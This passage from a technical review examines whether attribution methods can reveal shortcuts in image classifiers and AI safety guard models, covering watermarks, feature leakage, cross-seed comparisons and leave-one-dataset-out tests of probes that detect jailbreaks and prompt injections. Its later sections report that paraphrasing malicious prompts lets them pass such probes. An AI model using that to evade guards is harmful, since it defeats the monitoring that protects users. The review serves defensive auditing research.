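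The researchers then applied five methods to the same test images with and without the watermark: IG, Gradient SHAP (a relative of expected gradients), two versions of LRP, and deconvolution, an older technique that passes signals backwards through the network. They divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one, regardless of which data the network was trained on. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network at all, gave a similar pattern.

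The presence of the watermark explained 64 per cent of the variation in the ratio for IG, and 45 to 67 per cent across the five methods. Whether training had been confounded or balanced explained only 2 to 3 per cent. If the ratios were normally distributed, at 2 per cent an auditor given one ratio from each kind of network could pick the shortcut learner about 58 times in 100.

Reversing the colour code, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values, left the pictures and the networks' accuracy essentially the same. But the watermark now lowered the ratio under Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, and also under IG for the networks trained on confounded or balanced data. This may be because IG multiplies gradients by each pixel's distance from a baseline, usually zero, and a bright watermark is far from zero under one code and close to it under the other. Clark and colleagues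 didn't test the plain gradient, which isn't multiplied by this distance.

Some of the highlights on harmless watermarks in their results may have been faithful to the network, even though they were useless for finding a correlation in the training data. A network trained on balanced data may need to process the watermark to subtract it from the picture underneath. Networks that had never seen a watermark had an AUROC of 90 per cent on clean images but 85 per cent on the confounded test set, so the watermark evidently affected their output even though they had not learned it as a shortcut.

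The researchers also took the absolute value of every pixel's score. Signed totals might have separated the networks better, because a network that has learned "watermark means dog" should give the area a positive total for "dog", while in a network trained on balanced data, positive and negative scores might largely cancel out. The study tested one network architecture and used each method's default settings, so it doesn't show that the 2 to 3 per cent is a general limit.

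The difference between confounded and balanced training was small but consistent, and averaging over many images can make a small difference detectable if the auditor has something to compare it with. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) provides a comparison by training two networks in addition to the one being audited. One learns the same task from data in which a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex, is balanced across the labels. The other learns to predict the attribute itself. For each of the three networks, the method ranks the regions of each image by attribution and takes each region's median rank over the test set. If the audited network's ranking is closer to the attribute predictor's than the balanced network's is, this suggests a shortcut. The correlations between rankings were stable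 across seeds and changed with the strength of the association between attribute and label in the training data.

However, this method requires the auditor to name the attribute and have labels for it, so it can confirm and locate a suspected shortcut but can't discover an unsuspected one. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) also objects that aggregating attributions over a dataset assumes the shortcut contributes in the same place in every image. Pooling text attributions by word avoids that assumption when the shortcut is a single word, because it combines the word's attributions wherever it occurs.

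### Input gradients and feature leakage

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the basic assumption that inputs with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients.
2. Make one copy of the data that keeps only the top $k$ per cent of pixels in each image and another that keeps only the bottom $k$ per cent, with the remaining pixels set to zero.
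3. Train a new network of the same architecture on each copy.
4. Subtract the accuracy with the bottom pixels from the accuracy with the top ones.

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

Random rankings give an average of zero. The network is retrained because the original was never trained on images with most of their pixels missing, and might fail on them for that reason alone.

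The result was positive for simple networks trained on photographs of house numbers, but close to zero for those trained on pictures of clothing. It was negative for ResNets, a common type of image network, trained on the object datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 whenever $k$ was below about 40. In those cases, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest.

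This test assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original, which they may not. If two groups of pixels carry the same information, removing one has little effect, even if the original network used only that one. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath show in *Don't be fooled* that attributions computed for a chosen class can leak information about that class, so a retrained network might learn partly from the pattern of missing pixels.

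Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew which part of each image was informative. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same in both classes. Networks classified 99.99 per cent of the test images correctly, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradients highlighted both blocks. When the researchers trained new networks on images with the digit always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

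They call this feature leakage: the gradient highlights places where other examples have an informative feature, even though this example has nothing informative there. A small case shows how it can happen. Suppose an input has ten numbers, and one of the first five is 1 or −1, depending on the label, while all the others are 0. The function

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

classifies every example correctly. Its gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers, although four of them are 0 and contribute nothing. The paper proves that a similar solution exists for very wide networks with one hidden layer, with equally large gradients in every place that could hold the signal and none elsewhere. The gradient is a correct description of what would happen if a signal appeared in one of those places. It becomes misleading when an auditor reads it as a list of what produced this verdict.

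In this small case, gradient times input and zero-baseline IG would give the four empty places a score of 0. This doesn't help with the digit images, where the uninformative block contains a visible square. Shah and colleagues found leakage there with IG, SmoothGrad, LRP, guided backpropagation and occlusion. Occlusion covers part of the image and measures the change in output, so its result suggests that the square had some effect on the score, even though removing it rarely changed the prediction.

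Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs slightly altered to cause as many errors as possible, greatly reduced the problem. For networks trained this way, DiffROAR was positive at every $k$ below 100, and the gradients highlighted the digit and not the square. For DenseNet-121, another image network, DiffROAR at $k = 20$ rose from about −5 to about 15 percentage points. Adebayo and colleagues tested only networks trained in the ordinary way and acknowledge that this might explain some of their findings.

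Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, used an adversarially trained network to look for shortcuts in ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, without naming any cue in advance. For each class, they split the network's score into components that varied strongly between training images. A reviewer then looked at ten components per class. For each component, the reviewer saw the five training images that activated it most, attribution maps and an image generated to activate it. The review took about 45 seconds per class. After a second reviewer checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

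One of the shortcuts was a bird feeder, which made networks predict "hummingbird" when no bird was present. The researchers confirmed their findings with real photographs that showed the cue without the object, and ordinary networks made the same mistakes. They selected the photographs partly because networks misclassified them, so the photographs show that the shortcuts exist but don't measure how often they cause errors. The study also doesn't measure how many shortcuts the reviewers missed. It does show that people can find unknown shortcuts when they see training examples that contain the cue, though attribution was only one of the aids they had.

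Auditing an adversarially trained network in place of the one a company uses can suggest shortcuts that the data encourage, but it may miss quirks of the company's network. The adversarially trained network in this study classified 57.4 per cent of ImageNet test images correctly, against 84.8 per cent for a strong ordinary network trained on the same data.

### From pictures to prompts

Tests on text also need a control network, which can be shown without a further experiment. Finding a cue in a classifier that uses it doesn't show how often the method would highlight the same cue in a classifier that doesn't. Bastings and colleagues used their network without the shortcut only to check accuracy. Computing its attributions on the same test texts would have measured false alarms with little extra work. Eshuijs and colleagues came closer to such a control by comparing planted names with neutral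 ones, but all the networks in that comparison had learned a shortcut.

The difficulty with blur probably also applies to text, because sentence length and formal tone, like the grammar rule, are not tied to any particular word.

The brightness effect needs its own test in text classifiers, where the length of a token's embedding could act like brightness. Gradient times input and zero-baseline IG both multiply by the embedding, so a token with a long embedding might score highly in almost any classifier. Gradient norms don't include this factor. An auditor could test for the effect by comparing attributions with a ranking that ignores the classifier, such as one by embedding length or word rarity, much as Clark and colleagues used an edge filter.

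An attribution method might also credit a vivid slur because of what the language model learned before it was trained to detect harm. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze et al., 2024) supports this indirectly. The researchers fine-tuned BERT to classify sentences by grammatical gender, using versions of each sentence that were identical except for words such as "she" and "he". Attributions matched these words better when more of the network was fine-tuned or retrained, especially its embeddings, even though accuracy was equivalent. But the benchmark compares attributions with the words that determine the label, so a poor match could also mean that the network used other words.

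In ordinary toxicity data, slurs are both vivid and informative, so when a method highlights a slur, either property could be the reason. Telling the two apart would require training data in which slurs were equally common in harmful and harmless texts, for example because many of the harmless texts quoted abuse to report it.

Feature leakage seems plausible in text because harmful words can occur almost anywhere. In "How do I build a shed?", the gradient at "shed" could be large because putting "bomb" there would change the guard's verdict. An auditor might then wrongly suspect that the guard treats "shed" as a sign of harm. But for BERT on the toxicity comments, the gradient norm nearly always ranked the planted token first, even though the token's position varied. Leakage was evidently too weak to hide that cue, but it could still affect comments without an obvious cue.

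Removal-and-retraining tests on text also give less discouraging results than those on images. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, masked the tokens with the highest scores, retrained the network, computed new scores and repeated the process. Recomputing the scores accounts for redundant tokens, because once "great" is masked in a film review, a faithful method should give "liked" a high score. They tested attention weights, gradients, gradient times input and IG on eight datasets, with an LSTM and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. No method was consistently best. Whether a method beat random masking depended on the task and the network, and IG rarely performed well enough to justify its extra computation.

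Because such a test involves retraining, it never examines the original network alone. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this by fine-tuning the classifier from the start to handle masked tokens, so researchers can remove words without retraining it. This suits a developer still building a classifier better than an auditor who receives a finished one.

The watermark experiment would be easy to adapt to guards. A developer could put a row of asterisks before 80 per cent of the harmful prompts and 20 per cent of the harmless ones, before half of each, or before none, and train several guards on each version. They would then compute attributions for every guard on the same prompts with asterisks, and measure how much each guard's score changed when the asterisks were removed. If the asterisks' attributions were higher for guards whose scores changed more, the attributions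 would be faithful to the guard. If they were equally high for guards whose scores hardly changed, the asterisks would be getting high attributions simply because they stand out.

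## Comparing attributions across retrained networks

An auditor who finds a suspect cue in one guard model can retrain it on the same data with new random seeds and compare the models' attributions for the same prompts. If the attributions differ, the models may rely on different features, or the method may just be noisy. Matching attributions may mean that the models share a feature, or that the method highlights those words in almost any network.

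### Three networks that agree on the training data

The saturated classifier from earlier, $\min(1, s+h)$, outputs 1 if a prompt contains the shortcut $s$, the harm cue $h$ or both. If every training prompt contains both cues or neither, two simpler networks, $s$ alone and $h$ alone, produce the same outputs as this classifier on the training data, and no test on similar data can tell the three apart. The table gives each network's IG scores for a prompt with both cues, using a zero baseline, and the change in its output after three edits.

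| Network | IG for $s$ and $h$ | Remove only $s$ | Remove only $h$ | Add $s$ to a prompt with neither cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, s+h)$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| $s$ | 1 and 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| $h$ | 0 and 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The attributions differ because the networks differ. The network $h$ is the guard the company wanted, and the other two flag every harmless command. Averaging the attributions would hide this difference, because the mean scores of 0.5 and 0.5 fit only $h$. Since IG is linear, the mean scores are also correct for an ensemble that averages the three outputs. But that ensemble scores a harmless command 2/3, which none of the three networks does.

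The choice of edit also matters. Removing the shortcut from a prompt that contains both cues changes neither $\min(1, s+h)$ nor $h$, so a test that used only this edit would pass a guard that flags harmless commands. Adding the shortcut to a prompt with neither cue distinguishes the two functions, because it raises $\min(1, s+h)$ but not $h$.

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that two networks can classify every input identically and still have dissimilar gradients. The proof starts with any two-class network and almost any unrelated function $g$, then shifts $g$ up by a constant wherever the network predicts the positive class and down wherever it predicts the negative class. The result has the network's predictions but the gradients of $g$, except in an arbitrarily thin strip along the decision boundary. Implementation invariance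 doesn't rule this out, because it only applies to networks with identical scores, and these two share only their predictions.

### Networks with a shared encoder

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, measured how far attributions agree between text classifiers. Each classifier has a pretrained encoder, which turns the text into a list of numbers, and a small head, which turns those numbers into a label. The researchers used four encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) and four datasets: financial headlines, sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews, and biographies sorted by profession. For each of the 16 combinations, they trained two networks that differed only in the starting weights of the head. They also copied the first network, gave the copy a random head, and called this version "untrained".

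The comparison covered only texts that both networks classified the same way. For each text, it used the quarter of the tokens with the highest scores in each network. The overlap was the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The gradient methods used the L2 norm.

| Method | Overlap of two trained networks | Overlap of trained and "untrained" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
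| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| IG | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Two random quarters share a sixteenth of the tokens on average, so the overlap expected by chance is about 14 per cent:

$$\frac{1/16}{1/4 + 1/4 - 1/16} = \frac{1}{7}$$

All the figures are well above this. The measure is also stricter than it looks, since an overlap of 56 per cent means that about 72 per cent of one network's top tokens are also among the other's. But the overlap varies a lot between texts. Both networks classified one review of a "suspense yarn" as positive, yet their top six tokens had only "at" and "yarn" in common. One network's list included "substance" and "coloring", while the other's included "heart" and "suspense".

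Zafar and colleagues conclude that the methods can fail both tests, since equivalent networks should have the same attributions and an untrained network should have different ones. Their conclusion about the first test is too strong. The trained pairs agreed on 88 to 98 per cent of their verdicts, and the three toy networks show that networks can agree on all the data and still use different features. Some of the differences in attributions may therefore reflect real differences between the networks.

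The second part depends on what "untrained" means. The random-head network keeps the first network's encoder, including any changes training made to its last two layers. On the film-review sentences, where guessing would score about 50 per cent, the four "untrained" networks scored 21, 22, 30 and 80 per cent. A network that is wrong 79 per cent of the time has separated the classes quite well but reversed the labels. Much of what training achieved must therefore still be in the encoder, so IG's 50 per cent overlap does not show how much it would overlap with a network that had learned nothing.

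The chain rule suggests why a new head makes so little difference to gradient norms. The gradient for token $i$ is

$$g_i = J_i^{\top}u$$

where $J_i$ measures how the encoder's output responds to the token, and $u$ how the verdict responds to the encoder's output. A new head changes $u$ but not $J_i$. If the encoder is very sensitive to a token, the gradient will tend to be long for most heads. The norm also ignores signs, so reversing the labels leaves the ranking the same. SHAP scores have signs, and a reversed head would turn the highest scores into the lowest. This may account for much of the difference between SHAP and IG in the last column.

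SHAP described the individual networks better than IG by another measure. With BERT and whole film reviews, removing tokens in order of their SHAP scores changed the prediction after 10 per cent of the tokens on average. The figure was 39 per cent for IG and 58 per cent for a random order.

If a company retrains a whole guard, the overlap between seeds could be lower than in this study, because the new seed would affect more than the head and perhaps two layers. The overlap would also depend on the model. IG's overlap between trained networks averaged 40 per cent for RoBERTa and 74 per cent for the smaller version of BERT, although the two models had similar accuracy.

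*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) repeated the test with four starting points, using scores based on attention instead of gradients alone. Overlap averaged 36 per cent between trained networks and 20 per cent with an untrained one. A training method designed to make explanations more robust raised overlap between trained networks to 49 per cent but left overlap with the untrained network at about 20 per cent. This improvement is more convincing than if both had risen.

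### Sentences in place of words

Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) scored whole sentences in a follow-up, *More Than Words*. For SHAP, they hid entire sentences instead of single tokens. For IG, they added up the token scores in each sentence.

For BERT on film reviews, SHAP ranked exactly the same quarter of sentences highest in both trained networks in 53 per cent of reviews, but the top tokens never matched exactly. The trained and "untrained" networks had no top sentence in common in 49 per cent of reviews, compared with 8 per cent for tokens. Compared with token scores, sentence scores therefore agreed more between the two trained networks and less between the trained and "untrained" ones, which is the desired result. The pattern was similar for a set of medical abstracts, though with RoBERTa the sentence scores overlapped more with the "untrained" network on both datasets.

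The exception was a dataset called Wiki, where sentences overlapped less than tokens between trained networks, by a median of 4 to 25 percentage points depending on the encoder. Wiki contains Wikipedia articles with a promotional or neutral tone, and is separate from the Wikipedia comments on which Bastings and colleagues tested toxicity classifiers. Its articles have 117 sentences on average, compared with 10 for a film review. A promotional tone can run through a whole article, so many sentences may carry similar evidence, and small differences between networks could then change their order.

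With IG, scoring sentences increased the overlap between trained networks in most cases, but it also increased the overlap with the "untrained" network in 10 of 12 cases. A change that makes all attributions more alike, whatever the network has learned, doesn't help an auditor tell networks apart. Sentences are also too coarse for many shortcuts. "Write a birthday poem for my aunt" is a single sentence, so an auditor couldn't tell from its score whether the guard reacted to the verb.

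### Networks with only one cue, or none

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, tested how much attributions vary when all the networks have to use the same cue. They fine-tuned 200 copies of RoBERTa per dataset, changing only the seed. In one dataset of ten-word sentences, sentences in the first class contained the name "John" and those in the second contained "James". They computed attributions with layer-wise relevance propagation and correlated each network's scores with the mean of the others. The correlation was almost perfect, and nearly all the attribution fell on the name.

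They then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The networks could still classify perfectly, but the correlation for that class fell to about 0.7. Noise probably explains most of this drop, because the method can't highlight a word that isn't there. Some networks may also have detected that the random words made the sentences odd. The correlation was still far above the 0 expected from random scores. Words at the beginning and end of the sentence and near the replacement tended to score higher, so the networks' attributions were partly similar even for words unrelated to the class.

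A guard's "safe" verdict often depends on the absence of harmful content. Attributions for safe prompts may therefore vary more between seeds than those for harmful prompts, even if all the guards use the same features. An auditor who studied only wrongly flagged prompts would avoid some of this noise, but would miss cues that make a guard pass harmful prompts.

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) removed the cue. They fine-tuned BERT and the newer ModernBERT on artificial sequences, such as random full stops and commas, with random labels and ten seeds. Accuracy on new sequences was no better than chance, yet the top-scoring tokens followed a pattern. For ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the first position, while IG favoured full stops over commas. The patterns also differed between seeds by more than sampling error could explain, although no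 network had learned a useful feature.

These patterns may come partly from the networks themselves, since a network trained on random labels may really respond more to the first token. An auditor could still use the same design by training a few guards on shuffled labels. If a word gets as much attribution in these guards as in guards trained on the original labels, the attribution is poor evidence that the word predicts the label.

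### Comparing networks to detect a shortcut

Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, compared IG maps from networks trained on chest X-rays with and without watermarks that usually indicated the diagnosis. An ordinary image network's maps differed greatly between the two kinds of training, and the watermark-trained network seemed to use only the watermark. Maps from CLIP, which learns by matching images to text (here, the radiologists' reports), were similar after either kind of training. Palepu and Beam take this as support for their view that CLIP was more robust to the shortcut.

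Despite the similar maps, the watermark-trained CLIP network still relied heavily on the watermark shortcut. At the stage when Palepu and Beam computed the maps, its AUROC was 0.946 on images whose watermarks matched the diagnosis and 0.165 on images whose watermarks contradicted it. The ordinary network relied on the watermarks even more, with AUROCs of 1.000 and 0.001.

The method of Achara and colleagues, with its balanced network and attribute predictor, makes a more specific comparison. Two networks may rank image regions similarly just because both attend to the face or the lungs. To remove such common structure, the researchers use linear regression to predict the audited network's ranks from the balanced network's ranks, and do the same for the attribute predictor. They then correlate what the regressions leave unexplained:

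$$\rho = \text{corr}\left(e_{\text{audited}},\ e_{\text{attribute}}\right)$$

In one experiment, researchers trained networks to recognise blond hair, using images of which 99.5 per cent showed either blond women or men without blond hair. The correlation was 0.96 for one architecture and about 0.85 for another. It fell below zero as the researchers raised the share of exceptions to 40 per cent. In a similar experiment with chest X-rays and the patient's sex, it fell to around zero. A linear classifier could read a person's gender from the blond-hair network's internal activations almost equally well throughout. The comparison of attributions was evidently sensitive to how much the network used gender, whereas the linear classifier only showed that the information was present.

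To test whether the regions they had found mattered, Achara and colleagues weakened the network's response to regions associated with gender and strengthened its response to those associated with hair. For the first architecture, this raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 21 to 75 per cent, while applying the same weights to the wrong regions left accuracy at 21 per cent on average. The benefit was smaller for the second architecture and slight or absent for X-rays.

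Because the correlations are stable across seeds, the method is suited to finding shortcuts that the data encourage in many networks, but not a quirk of one seed. A version for guards could rank grammatical roles instead of regions, since word positions don't correspond between prompts. It would compare the audited guard with one trained on equal shares of commands and questions in each class, and with a classifier that tells commands from questions.

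### Averaging over many networks

Retraining can also be used to make explanations more stable. Black and colleagues trained 500 networks on each of five tabular datasets and 200 on each of two image datasets. They compared gradients for the same input across seeds and, as a control, gradients for different inputs within one network. On a small credit-risk dataset, two networks shared 27 per cent of their five most important features for the same applicant, hardly more than the 20 per cent shared by two different applicants in one network. On an income dataset, the figures were 83 and 46 per cent. High agreement can therefore come partly from features that a network weights heavily for everyone.

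Averaging the gradients of several networks roughly doubled agreement on the main measures. Black and colleagues also propose ensembles that withhold a verdict unless the majority is statistically significant. At a 5 per cent significance level, an ensemble of five can never give a verdict, because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625. An ensemble of ten needs at least nine matching votes. Ensembles of ten withheld a verdict on 3 to 6 per cent of inputs in six of the seven datasets and on 29 per cent in the credit-risk data. A company could send these inputs to human reviewers, but it would have to run ten classifiers on every prompt.

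Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets and found that ordinary ensembles need impractically many networks to give consistent explanations. To enlarge the ensembles without training more networks, they added copies with slightly altered weights and networks taken from paths between two trained networks along which the error stays nearly constant. Combining these techniques improved the results up to fivefold for the same number of trained networks.

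A stable explanation of an ensemble isn't an explanation of the one guard a company uses. Caraker and colleagues accept this trade-off. They recommend averaging over at least 25 networks, and describe the result as an account of what a class of models learns, not of any single model. To decide whether one feature really ranks above another, they take the difference $\Delta$ between the two attributions in each of $M$ networks and compute

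$$Z = \frac{|\bar\Delta|}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{M}}$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the mean difference and $\hat\sigma$ its standard deviation. They treat the ranking as unstable if $Z$ is below 1.96.

In the toy example, $\Delta$ is 0, 1 and −1, so the mean is 0 and the two cues tie on average. Three copies of $\min(1, s+h)$ would also have a mean of 0. The standard deviation is 1 for the toy example and 0 for the three copies. An auditor looking for network-specific features therefore needs the spread, which the mean doesn't show.

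*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) takes a stricter approach and keeps a ranking of two features only if all equally good models agree on it. With the toy networks, this approach would not rank the shortcut against the harm cue. It is a cautious way to identify what the models share, but it discards the disagreements that might reveal a network-specific feature. The paper leaves neural networks to future work, partly because the set of equally good networks may be too large to estimate.

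### Separating noise from real differences

An auditor who can retrain a guard could proceed in three steps:

1. Repeat the attribution on one guard. Methods such as SHAP and SmoothGrad need fresh random samples each time. IG gives the same scores every time, so the auditor should vary settings that ought not to matter, such as the choice between two reasonable baselines.
2. Compute attributions for guards trained with other seeds, using the same prompts. If they agree with each other about as well as the repeats on one guard did, there is no sign of a difference between the guards.
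3. Edit the suspected cue in every guard's input and record the change in score. The auditor should both remove the cue from prompts that contain it and add it to prompts that don't.

The first step can reveal surprising noise. In the sentence study, Zafar and colleagues ran SHAP ten times on one BERT network and the same film reviews. The overlap between runs was a median of 62 percentage points higher for sentences than for tokens. Since overlap cannot exceed 100 per cent, the token overlap was at most 38 per cent in at least half the reviews. Yet in the earlier study, two different BERT networks had a token overlap of 68 per cent on the same dataset. Attributions from two networks should not overlap more than those from repeated runs on one network. This may be because the comparison between networks reused the same random samples, which would have given both sets of attributions similar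 errors and raised their overlap.

The second step also needs a chance level. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) obtains one by shuffling the scores within each recording before measuring agreement between seeds. For text, guards trained on shuffled labels would be a stricter control because they would also reproduce any preference for certain positions or punctuation marks.

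The third step shows which explanation fits:

| Attribution on the cue | Effect of editing the cue | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High in all guards | Large in all guards | Shared feature |
| High in some guards | Large in the same guards only | Network-specific feature |
| High in some guards | About the same in all guards | Noise in the attribution |
| High in all guards | Small in all guards | Artefact of the method |
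| Low in all guards | Large in some guards | Network-specific feature that the method missed |

The comparison works only if the auditor edits the same words for every guard. *ToxiTrace* (2026) compares two Chinese toxicity classifiers based on RoBERTa, one with ordinary training and the other trained with an objective meant to improve its explanations. Masking the passages identified from each classifier's gradients lowered the second classifier's confidence more. But the passages differed between the classifiers, so the larger drop could mean that the second relied more on toxic words or that its gradients located them better. Because the training objectives also differed, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the seed.

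The number of guards also limits the conclusion. If the audited guard reacts to an exclamation mark and nine retrained guards don't, the feature is clearly not universal. But retraining once more might bring it back, because the share of seeds that would produce it could still be as high as 28 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence, since $(1-0.28)^9 \approx 0.05$).

As of December 2026, there appears to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that retrains a toxicity or hate-speech classifier with several seeds and compares the attributions. It is less clear whether such a study exists for guard models. The 35 toxicity classifiers of Gomez and colleagues would be a good starting point because they differ only in their seed and disagree on many texts. Researchers could take the texts on which two of these classifiers disagree, compute attributions for both, and remove the highlighted words from both inputs.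 They could then find out whether the classifiers use different features or weigh the same ones slightly differently.

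## Leaving out whole datasets to find dataset-dependent features

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) uses the same training method each time but leaves a different dataset out of the training data. Unlike retraining with a new seed, this changes the data. If a feature loses its weight whenever a particular dataset is missing, it probably identifies that dataset and may have little to do with harm.

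### Testing on a dataset the probe never saw

Fomin trained activation probes to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. The malicious prompts include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material such as an email or a tool's output). The full set has about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, and 47 per cent of them are malicious.

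With one very small dataset merged into another, the collection has six datasets with only malicious prompts, five with only benign ones and six with both. Any feature that identifies one of the eleven single-label datasets also predicts the label. Mosscap, a set of about 10,000 password attacks, is an extreme case. Fomin put the same system prompt, containing the password "LIGHTHOUSE", before every attack, so a probe could learn to flag that system prompt and ignore the user's message.

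Ordinary cross-validation splits the prompts into five parts at random and tests on each part after training on the other four. It would miss this shortcut for the same reason a random held-out test misses the grammar rule. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO) trains on every dataset except one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. The probes were logistic regressions on the activations at the end of the user's message.

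| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, tested dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

AUC, also called AUROC, is the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign one. The Llama probe therefore puts about one such pair in 250 in the wrong order under cross-validation, and about one in 11 on unfamiliar datasets.

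The drop in accuracy varies a lot between datasets. On the Jayavibhav dataset, accuracy was 94.5 per cent when the probe had trained on other prompts from the same source and 69.1 per cent when it hadn't. On Safeguard, the figures were 97.9 and 96.7 per cent. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but with the tested dataset left out of training, the Llama probe caught 91 per cent of the prompts in AdvBench and 43 per cent of those in HarmBench.

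The AUC of 0.912 pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Part of the gap may therefore come from whole datasets scoring higher or lower, even if the probe still ranks malicious prompts above benign ones within each dataset. Such shifts would still be a failure for a company that uses a single threshold.

LODO shows that something doesn't carry over to new data, but it doesn't identify what. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found a similar collapse and then looked for the cause by editing prompts. GPT-4o made malicious prompts harmless without changing their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". For AdvBench and HarmBench, probes on three language models classified only 21 to 37 per cent of the new versions as benign. When GPT-4o also paraphrased them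 to remove their typical phrasing, the figure rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. Paraphrasing changes several things at once, but such a large increase suggests that the probes had learned the phrasing as a shortcut.

### The retention score

To look for individual shortcuts, Fomin trained further probes on SAE features, which are easier to interpret than raw activations. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ in the probe trained on all the data, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is missing. The retention score is the smallest ratio between the two:

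$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A score near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. A score near 0 means most of the weight depends on one dataset, and a negative score means the weight changes sign. Fomin limits the scores to between 0 and 2, so a change of sign counts as 0. Because the score is a minimum, removing a single dataset can be enough to lower it, but it can fail to reveal a feature whose weight grows when a dataset is missing.

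For a single prompt, feature $j$ adds $z_jw_j$ to the probe's output, where $z_j$ is how strongly the feature is active. Since the probe is linear, this is both gradient times input and IG from a zero baseline. Fomin multiplies it by the retention score:

$$a_j = z_j\,w_j\,r_j$$

Suppose one feature has $z = 2$, $w = 1.5$ and $r = 0.03$. It contributes 3.0 to the output, but its weighted score is 0.09. Another feature, with $z = 1$, $w = 1$ and $r = 0.98$, contributes 1.0 and has a weighted score of 0.98, so it now ranks first.

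The weighted scores no longer accurately describe how the classifier reached its verdict. The first feature added 3.0, and it will do so again on the next such prompt. The weighted scores also lose completeness, since they sum to 1.07 while the contributions sum to 4.0. An auditor looking for shortcuts would do better to rank features by $z_jw_j(1-r_j)$, which is 2.91 for the first feature and 0.02 for the second.

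Fomin examined the 50 SAE features with the largest weights and counted those with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. This gave 14 shortcuts on Llama (28 per cent) and 22 on Gemma (44 per cent). On Llama, the share rises from 14 per cent with a threshold of 0.3 to 56 per cent with a threshold of 0.7. With the threshold at 0.5, extending the list to 200 features raises the Llama share from 28 to 43 per cent. The ranking by retention is therefore more informative than any one count.

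Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active less than 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often, so they looked like reasonable signs of an attack. But one of those six kept only 3 per cent of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out, and comparing frequencies alone would have missed it. The split is also sensitive to the cut-off, since only one feature would be in the second group if the cut-off were 2 instead of 1.5.

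In one of Fomin's examples, the prompt asks the model to play an AI from a world without restrictions and explain some dangerous chemistry. The two largest contributions come from features labelled "toxic roleplay" (15.89) and "harmful AI responses" (13.44), which seem appropriate. The third comes from "non-English/encoding" (10.79), and "garbled characters" and "multilingual" are also in the top ten, although the prompt contains no foreign or garbled text. An auditor would have to work out why. These features may get their weight from a multilingual jailbreak dataset in the collection, or their labels, which summarise the texts that activate each feature most, may be wrong. Retention scores would help the auditor decide, but the example doesn't include them.

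The weighting changed which features ranked in the top 20 for 98.1 per cent of 1,000 prompts. The features that dropped out had an average retention of 0.265, and those that replaced them averaged 0.990. Multiplying by retention pushes down features with low retention, so this result is close to inevitable and doesn't show that the new explanations are better. Fomin leaves human evaluation to future work, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have done it.

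The SAE probe also did not produce the Llama result of 0.912. Its AUC on unfamiliar datasets was 0.838. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise found that SAE probes often do worse than ordinary logistic regression when prompts are changed. On Gemma, however, Fomin's SAE probe did better than the raw probe, with an accuracy of 76.2 against 68.3 per cent. Whichever probe does better, the two may use different shortcuts.

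### Stable shortcuts and unstable intended features

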